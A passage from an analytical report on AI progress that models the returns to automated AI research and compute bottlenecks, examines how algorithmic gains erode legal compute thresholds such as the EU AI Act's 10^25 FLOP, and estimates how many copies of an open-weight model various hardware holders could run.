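If r is below 1, progress continues but its growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total. With r = 2 and a first doubling that takes a year, infinitely many doublings would happen within two years in the model. Real progress would stop well before that, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

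Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. Using averages of these estimates, and assuming that efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation.

The 17-month figure depends on their averages, which imply that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, because larger teams duplicate work, and in other models of AI research doubling the researchers at most doubles the pace. If it exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the 17 months would become about 23.

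Ho sees reasons to revise the estimates of r both up and down. The estimates assume that software improves threefold a year, the rate his 2024 study found. If the true rate is tenfold, r should be higher. Ho expects it to be several times higher, but if the growth rate of research effort is unchanged, r would be only about 2.1 times higher (ln 10/ln 3).

In the other direction, the estimates count gains from training larger models as research progress. If much of the transformer's value appeared only because compute grew, past progress overstates what research could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Ho thinks the estimates could be far too high for this reason. A company that already has a large cluster would still get the full benefit of a new invention like the transformer at once, without buying more chips. But such inventions are rare. Gundlach and colleagues found only two in about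 a decade.

### When research needs experiments

The simple model also leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, extended the model so that research effort depends on both labour and compute for experiments. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the condition r > 1 still applies. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require discoveries to become so much easier as software improves that human researchers could set one off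 without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per researcher, the two must be good substitutes. This calculation gave σ = 2.58, which is high enough to allow an explosion.

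They then allowed for the growth of AI models. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training runs, experiments become more expensive as those runs grow, even while chips get cheaper. On this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

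The data are not good enough to show which of the two results is right. There are 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, as they acknowledge, but the second calculation depends on measuring that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year that implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but their ratios of research to training compute differ by a factor of 27.

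Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who has written several of the main studies of the subject, thinks that an explosion could get past these obstacles. One argument for this view is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, if the same advance makes final training runs equally efficient, the number of frontier-sized experiments that a company can run doesn't change. Learning more from small experiments is a more promising approach. If researchers could predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many useful tests. AI researchers might become very good at this, but nobody has shown that such predictions stay reliable for the inventions that matter most.

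Time is also a limit. Chan and colleagues note that leading training runs can take three months or more, and a larger workforce cannot learn the result of a run before it finishes. Developers can improve an existing model with further training in the meantime, but it is unclear by how much.

### Evidence from 2026

AI systems already do a lot of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. But AI could do a large share of the work without creating a self-sustaining loop, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a bigger one.

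Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, since software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and past data suggest that its response to efficiency is about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Multiplying the three values gives about 0.6, below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the product has been rising.

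Chan and colleagues also state that AI progress has not reached the threshold, but they cite this same calculation, so this is not independent evidence. The result also depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the required figure drops to 7%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

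The 9% is also uncertain. In a survey by METR, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain with one of its 2026 models. Both figures are people's own impressions of the total benefit of using AI, but the calculation depends on the extra benefit from making AI slightly better.

Newer models don't settle the disagreement about bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let more AI researchers run on the same chips from those that let AIs take over tasks only humans could do before. It leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which much of the dispute is about. Ho expects those shortages to be severe enough to prevent the most extreme acceleration, but he gives about a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in one year.

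Companies could reduce the uncertainty with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress if they doubled only their researchers, and if they doubled only their chips. A better test would be to give teams randomly chosen numbers of researchers and chips, but that would be expensive.

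## Legal compute thresholds and how better algorithms move them

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or limits. The best-known is the EU's 10^25 FLOP. Governments have written such thresholds into law while researchers still disagree about how fast software improves. If better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models with abilities it once covered.

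A capability threshold depends instead on what a model can do, such as breaking into computer systems by itself. This is closer to what lawmakers worry about, but developers have to build the model before anyone can test it.

The legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a round number close to the size of the largest training runs of 2023. Nothing special happens to a model when its training passes that figure. Compute thresholds also don't mark the hardware at which some kind of AI first becomes possible. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain was an estimate of that hardware level, but it is a speed, whereas the legal thresholds are total amounts of computation.

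### Why lawmakers count computation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of training compute mostly on practical grounds. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can ask questions before the model exists. A company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Finally, scaling laws link more compute to lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable.

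That final connection is the weakest. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

They would count only pre-training, the first training run, because scaling laws describe that run, later rounds usually added only about 1% to the compute, and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes a running total impractical. But they cite estimates that later rounds can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. They also wrote before reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and made later training more important. The AI Act counts the later rounds too.

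### What the thresholds trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, plus a test of what the model generates | copyright policy, public summary of training content | applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | applies since August 2025 |
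| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models of DNA or RNA | reports on plans, security and safety tests | revoked in January 2025 |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 operations | published safety plans, incident reports | enacted in 2025 |
| MIRI treaty proposal | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP | supervision or prohibition | proposal only |

The EU's lower compute threshold helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), the model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that if a developer makes a smaller or more efficient version of a general-purpose model after training it, that version also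 counts as general-purpose.

Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market. The provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 51*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

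The Commission's guidelines also give a provider's duties to a company that modifies somebody else's model, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as the whole pre-training of DeepSeek-V3. A company could therefore change a model's abilities considerably and stay far below the threshold.

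President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, and to report how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The order also set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, which applied to anyone who possessed one, whatever they used it for. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

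California's 2025 law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company would avoid them even if computing became cheap enough for it to exceed the threshold.

The strictest thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) summarises an agreement proposed by MIRI's governance team, which would halt work on superintelligence until developers can do it safely. Governments would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require declaration, approval and oversight for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3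 used more than three times the 10^24 limit, and Chinchilla, at 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval. A machine running at one petaflop/s would take 116 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 32 years to reach 10^24.

### The unfinished European review

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary, for example because of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

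In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans for the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported revising it and letting companies rebut the presumption.

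An internal document from early 2026 set out the Commission's priorities for implementing the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them. But according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026), the Commission gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designating models as systemic risks. Those criteria matter most for models below 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission can designate even though the presumption of systemic risk doesn't cover them.

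Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months. No amending act appears to have followed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) describes the panel's work that November on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control, but doesn't mention the threshold. The review may be continuing elsewhere.

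### How quickly a fixed figure erodes

France and Germany have asked for a higher figure, but better algorithms are a reason to consider a lower one. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, then after t years a model with the ability that once took 10^25 FLOP needs

10^25 / g^t

At 3× a year, that is 10^25/9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. At 10× a year, it is 10^23.

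| Yearly software progress | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 20× | 5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

The last row uses Scher's estimate of catch-up, the relevant kind of progress here. At Anson Ho's central guess of 10× a year, the compute needed to match a 10^25 FLOP model falls within two years to the EU's lower threshold, where regulators consider whether a model is general-purpose. With the most extreme correction for selection bias, which reduces progress to 1.13× a year, the requirement after two years would still be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the legal threshold would be only slightly out of date.

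A single rate of algorithmic progress also doesn't fit models of every size. Gains that grow with scale help a developer less at 10^23 FLOP than at 10^25, so a rate measured among large models overstates how quickly small ones catch up.

In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A machine running at one petaflop/s would need 317 years to perform that much computation. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, then after three years the same machine could train an equally capable model in about 12 years. At 10 times a year, it would need less than four months. Because the rate is uncertain, it is unclear whether training such a model would by then require an organisation with many chips or could be done by an individual willing to wait a few months.

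The MIRI proposal faces the same problem even though its limits are lower. Someone who trains just below 10^24 FLOP could match an older model trained with 10^25 FLOP after about two years if algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, or after one year at 10×. Software would probably improve more slowly without large training runs, but Barnett's figures suggest it wouldn't stop improving. A limit on training also doesn't restrict the copying of existing models.

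### Old abilities spread while the leaders advance

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money, including developers who were already ahead.

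Suppose a small developer can use 10^24 FLOP and a leading one 5 × 10^26, and over a year methods become ten times as efficient. The small developer can now train a model that took 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. The leader can train one that would have taken 5 × 10^27, which nobody had built before, and it still has 500 times as much compute as the small developer.

Whether this lead makes the public safer depends on the danger. In computer security, a defender with the newest model may find and repair weaknesses before an attacker with last year's model can use them. But help with making a biological weapon stays dangerous however good other people's models become. Pilz, Heim and Brown see the lead as a period of warning, because leading developers usually discover a dangerous ability first, and governments can learn about it from them and prepare before it spreads.

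The two effects require opposite changes to a legal threshold. A regulator has to lower the figure as access spreads if it wants to keep covering an old ability, but raise it as the leaders use more compute if it wants to keep watching only them. Heim and Koessler accept both reasons for changing the figure. They would also raise it if models just above it turned out to be harmless, or if so many small developers crossed it that oversight became too expensive. A better-prepared society is another reason to raise it, while more numerous or more capable attackers are a reason to lower it.

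### How many models cross the line

If regulators leave the thresholds unchanged, more and more models will exceed them as developers use more computing. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected the total computing used for AI, with median growth of about 4.1× a year. They then assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided this share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

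| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Their method also reproduced the number of models above several thresholds between 2020 and 2023, and every count fell inside the 90% intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years.

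Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar estimates of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 count ranges from 61, if investment levels off and only one or two companies keep up, to 528, if investment booms and spreads among many developers. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

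The number of models the law covers may differ from both forecasts. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, while a regulator might count them separately. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never reach the European market, and that it is unclear whether the rules for general-purpose models cover image and video generators. However, companies that modify a large model could add to the total.

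Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But the rule would stop covering developers who build an ability that was new two years earlier, just as the access effect made it available to many more people.

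### More thinking in place of more training

All these counts measure training compute, but a developer can also improve a model's answers by using more compute to produce each one. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this could undermine training thresholds in two ways, and Ruiloba Portilla compares both with public data.

In the first case, someone trains a model below the threshold, then lets it reason for so long that it performs like a much larger one. The fear is that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27. Reasoning models have already closed part of that gap. On some science and mathematics tests, learning to reason at length improved results about as much as using ten times the training compute.

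Ruiloba Portilla combined published test results with estimates of training compute to compare how many tokens the best models at each level of compute needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (25 times) more inference for a tenfold reduction in training compute, in line with the 10 to 100 times that Villalobos and Atkinson had expected. But his token counts give a ratio of only 14, or about 1.16 orders of magnitude.

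The exchange looks even more favorable when measured in FLOP, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. At 20 tokens of training text per parameter, 10^24 FLOP trains a model with about 91 billion parameters, and 10^25 FLOP trains one with about 289 billion. The smaller model uses roughly 4.5 times as much compute on the test as the larger one. This extra compute would equal the compute saved in training only after about 40 million runs of the test. A company serving users worldwide may use that much, but someone who wants to solve a few hard problems will not, and would have good reason to train the smaller model.

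In Ruiloba Portilla's data, however, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined. Models with more training compute also did better at any given number of tokens. If that pattern holds, training compute still limits what longer reasoning can achieve. That limit may be rising, since on most of the tests the number of tokens models could use before their scores levelled off grew over time.

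How well extra reasoning substitutes for training compute also varies between tasks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. It gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests how well models use software tools while helping a customer. Larger models tended to benefit more on the harder tests, so extra reasoning may be a poor substitute for training compute for the tasks that worry regulators.

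This evidence is thin. The figure of 1.4 comes from one test, and the training compute of most closed models is known only from outside estimates. The models differ in age, so some of the apparent advantage of training compute may come from newer methods. Ruiloba Portilla also didn't examine repeated attempts at the same problem. These could be especially useful to an attacker, who can often see at once whether an attempt has worked.

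Ord's second argument concerns training itself. A developer lets a model reason at length to produce better answers than its quick ones, then trains a new model of similar size on those answers. The new model can give answers of that quality with less reasoning, and the developer repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a similar cycle to learn the board game Go.

Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe whether companies do this with language models, but he found that conditions increasingly favor it. Each year, models shrink by nearly half relative to the size Chinchilla's rule recommends, which makes their output cheaper. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary enormously with the method of averaging.

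Whether a threshold covers this cycle depends on which compute the law counts. A developer who generates ten tokens for every one it keeps, using a model with N parameters, uses about 20N FLOP on generation for each kept token, compared with 6N on training. The AI Act includes the generation compute in the total. A count restricted to pre-training, which Heim and Koessler recommended, would leave out most of it.

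### Whether the thresholds are worth keeping

Dean Ball, an American writer on technology policy, argued while Biden's order was in force that compute is the wrong thing to regulate. His *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional, compares the order with American banking law, which is stricter for larger banks. Banks want to grow despite the stricter rules, whereas AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. He cites a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with, by his figures, an eighteenth of the parameters. He also describes a method from Sakana AI, a Japanese company, that combines existing open models into a better one with very little compute.

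Ball concludes that a regulator has two bad options. If it raises the threshold as the frontier advances, the rules apply only to the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon build models with the same abilities. If it leaves the threshold alone, the rules eventually cover much of the industry. He would rather adapt existing law and have government agencies develop voluntary testing standards, but he would accept reporting requirements for training runs at the frontier.

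Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere's non-profit laboratory, reached a similar conclusion in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to identify the dangerous models. She would still use compute thresholds, but would adjust them as developers release new models and combine them with other measures of risk. The Brussels think-tank CERRE (2025) objects on legal grounds that the AI Act began with technology-neutral rules and that its one-dimensional thresholds depart from that principle.

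Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what the threshold is for. They want it to be a first filter that identifies which models regulators should examine and makes companies investigate their own risks. Evaluations of the model should then determine which precautions it needs. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, but a regulator can later lift any precautions that prove unnecessary. They also don't think developers can easily avoid the rules by training with less compute, because with the same methods this produces a less capable and so less risky model.

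This answers Ball's complaint about covering too many models better than his complaint about missing some, because a model below the threshold never gets the evaluation that could reveal a problem. Heim and Koessler expect better methods to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. That may be reasonable if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. But if it falls by a factor of ten each year, it has already fallen more than tenfold during the EU's review, which has taken over a year.

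They also suggest combining compute with other measures, such as evaluation results or the number of users. This would help with models already on the market but not with decisions before training, when neither figure exists. A threshold in effective compute would correct for software progress, but a regulator would need an agreed figure for the rate of that progress. Over three years, Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year compounds to a total gain of anywhere from 8× to 125,000×, so a company and its regulator could easily disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold.

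## What a copied model lets its holder run

Compute thresholds apply to whoever trains a model. Someone who copies a finished model does almost no computation, and what they can do next depends on which of four things they have:

- the weights, which are the numbers that training produced
- the code for training the model and for running it
- the methods, meaning the rest of the training recipe, such as the choice of data and settings and the knowledge of what failed
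- the outputs, which anyone with access to the model can collect and use to train another one.

Weights are the quickest to use because they need no further training. The file contains the result of all the training, and its size depends on the number of parameters, not on how much computing it took to set them.

For example, the developer of Mistral Large 4, a French model with about a trillion parameters, published its weights on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). If the developer used 15 trillion training tokens, about as many as for DeepSeek-V3, pre-training took roughly 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a machine running at one petaflop/s 148 years. Downloading the 1.1-terabyte file over a one-gigabit office connection takes about two and a half hours.

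The holder of a copied model still needs software that arranges the weights correctly, passes tokens through them and divides the work among chips. Such software is freely available for open-weight models, but a secret model may need code that its developer has never published. The holder also needs accelerators, electricity and people who can keep the hardware running.

A copy doesn't include later updates either, and these can come quickly. Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning before publishing the weights. A copy of the preview would have lacked this extra training, during which Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%.

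### One or two servers

Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, written at the time of the preview, gives 49 billion active parameters. The lower figure may leave out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model, includes in the 52 billion.

At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 terabytes. For each token, the model selects 4 of its 128 experts and adds one that every token uses, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The next token may need a different four, so all the weights have to be in memory, as with any mixture-of-experts model.

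Unsloth recommends about 1.2 terabytes of memory, which leaves some room for the text the model is processing. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the holder needs two such servers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, lists 192 gigabytes for the newer B200 chip. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes, so one is enough.

Holders can also shrink the file by storing each number with fewer bits, which is called quantisation:

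| Bits per parameter | Memory needed | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 terabytes | eight B200s or sixteen H100s |
| 4 | 630 gigabytes | four B200s |
| 2 | 310–390 gigabytes | a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes |
| 1 | 256–270 gigabytes | the same desktop computer |

At four bits per parameter, the parameters alone would take up 525 gigabytes. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the official 4-bit file at about 610 gigabytes. The file is larger because it also stores the scaling factors that convert the low-precision numbers back into usable ones.

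Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that staff at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, ran a version of the model on a single Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory. It produced about 15 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Heavy compression reduces accuracy. Unsloth, which made the compressed files, says that in its own tests the 2-bit version kept 95% of the original's accuracy in choosing the most likely next token, and the 1-bit version kept 91%. Small differences at each token could add up over a long task.

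### Why the chips wait for memory

Large 4 needs 2 × (52 × 10^9) ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token. A B200 peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At that rate, a server with eight B200s should produce about 190,000 tokens a second.

It cannot get close to that for a single user. Each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch the active weights from memory again every time. That is 52 gigabytes per token at 8 bits. Dean gives the B200 a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, so the limit for eight chips is

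(64 × 10^12) / (52 × 10^9) ≈ 1,230 tokens per second,

less than a hundredth of the arithmetic limit.

The remedy is to serve many conversations at once, so that the chips use each number several times after fetching it. This works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, because different conversations need different experts. If the model chooses its experts evenly, the chance that a given expert goes unused at a given step with 200 conversations is (124/128)^200, or about 0.2%. The server therefore has to read nearly the whole file at every step.

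Each conversation also has a cache of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to process the text again. The cache takes up memory, and the chips have to read it too. A server with eight B200s has about 430 gigabytes left after loading 1.1 terabytes of weights, or about 2 gigabytes for each of 200 conversations. Reading everything in memory 40 times a second produces 40 tokens a second for each conversation and 8,000 in total. That uses about 4% of the server's arithmetic capacity, and delays in passing data between chips would lower that share further.

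Larger installations produce more tokens per chip. NVIDIA claims that its 72-chip system runs Mistral Large 3, Large 4's smaller predecessor, at more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt, with 40 tokens a second for each user. At 1.7 kilowatts per chip, Dean's figure for a B200 in a data centre, that is about 8,500 tokens a second per chip. Large 4 has more active parameters, so it would run at around 6,700, nearly seven times the 1,000 per chip in the small server. Some of the advantage comes from using 4 bits, and some from spreading the experts over more chips, so that each chip stores fewer experts and uses each one for more tokens. Because NVIDIA is describing its own product, its figure is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical result.

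### How many copies the training cluster could run

A developer that has just trained a model also has the hardware to run a great many copies of it. Training on D tokens takes as much compute as running the model on 3D tokens, so if training took T seconds, the same cluster at the same utilisation can produce

3D/T tokens per second.

The size of the model makes no difference. A larger model costs more to run, but training it in the same time also takes a larger cluster. With 15 trillion training tokens and 90 days of training, the result is

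3 × (15 × 10^12) / (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 5.8 million tokens per second,

or 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

The weakest assumption here is that utilisation is the same for training and running the model. Training can reach about 40%, but the small server in the example reached only 4% when running the model, which would reduce the total to 58,000 copies. NVIDIA's claimed rate is about 28% of the 16-bit peak, which would give around 400,000 copies.

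Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used the same reasoning to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the cluster that trained it. He assumed that training used about 10 trillion tokens and took 115 days. He also expected each later generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Under the formula, the extra data would multiply the number of copies by ten with each generation.

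In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, expected a far larger number, writing that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, running 300 million copies for a year would take about 10^31 FLOP, which matches Cotra's low estimate for training transformative AI. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Karnofsky's figure depends on a training run hundreds of thousands of times as large.

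Dean estimates how many copies a leading company might run for AI research in 2027 using only 6% of its computing power. Unlike the simple formula, his calculation accounts for memory bandwidth, and it shows that running copies faster greatly reduces their total output. A thousand of the specialised chips he imagines could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, which would produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total. His forecast lies between these extremes.

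| Estimate | Computing power | What one copy uses | Copies | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above | cluster that trains on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days | 10 tokens/s | 580,000 | 5.8 million |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | training cluster | 10 tokens/s | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Davidson's cluster, counted in brains | training cluster | 10^15 FLOP/s | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Karnofsky | training compute of the first human-level AI | one year of running | several hundred million | not comparable |
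| Dean, early 2027 | 6% of a leading company's | 230 tokens/s | 300,000 | 69 million |
| Dean, late 2027 | 6% of a leading company's | 430 tokens/s | 600,000 | 258 million |

Dean's copy counts look similar to Davidson's, but Dean's copies work 23 to 43 times as fast and use a small part of a much larger fleet. At Davidson's speed of 10 tokens a second, Dean's late-2027 figure would be about 26 million copies.

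The number of copies a cluster can run depends as much on how a copy is defined as on the hardware. Davidson's cluster runs 300,000 copies if each one produces 10 tokens a second, but only 3,000 if each one has as much computing power as a brain. No fixed number of tokens corresponds to an hour of human work. People type about one token a second and read about five, while a model may answer some questions in a few tokens and use a million on others. These estimates therefore measure how much text a cluster can produce better than how many workers it replaces.

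They also assume that one organisation runs the model on one cluster, but many organisations can run a published or leaked model on many clusters. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Running Large 4 at 4% of their peak speed, they could support about 770 million copies, each at 10 tokens a second.

### Three holders

The uses of a copied model depend on how much hardware its holder has. The table compares three sizes of cluster, all running Large 4 on B200s at the small server's rate of 1,000 tokens a second per chip. The training times assume 40% utilisation.

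| | One server | A thousand accelerators | A national cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of B200s | 8 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Power | 14 kilowatts | 1.7 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Tokens per second | 8,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Copies at 10 tokens/s | 800 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Further training on 100 billion tokens | 45 days | 9 hours | 5 minutes |
| Daily output at Mistral's price | $1,450 | $180,000 | $18 million |

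A company can run a private assistant or a few hundred automated programmers on a single server, whose chips cost about $400,000 by Dean's figures. Adapting the model is harder than running it. The usual training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, to store the weight, its next adjustment and a record of earlier ones. That comes to 17 terabytes for Large 4, which is more than ten such servers can hold. The holder can instead leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones. Training these on a billion tokens of company documents would take about 11 hours.

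Selling access from one server is a poor business. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, the server would earn $1,450 a day if customers bought everything it could produce, before the owner paid for electricity, chips and staff. A competitor that gets seven times as many tokens from each chip could charge much less. According to news.at, the licence allows commercial use and further training, but a lawful holder would need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model as a service.

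A holder with a thousand accelerators can adjust every weight, and do so often. It could train specialised versions for law, engineering or computer security, and serve a whole industry. If it had the recipe and the data, it could also train a model of Large 4's size from scratch in about 54 days. The copy saves an organisation of this size both the training and the work of finding out how to do it.

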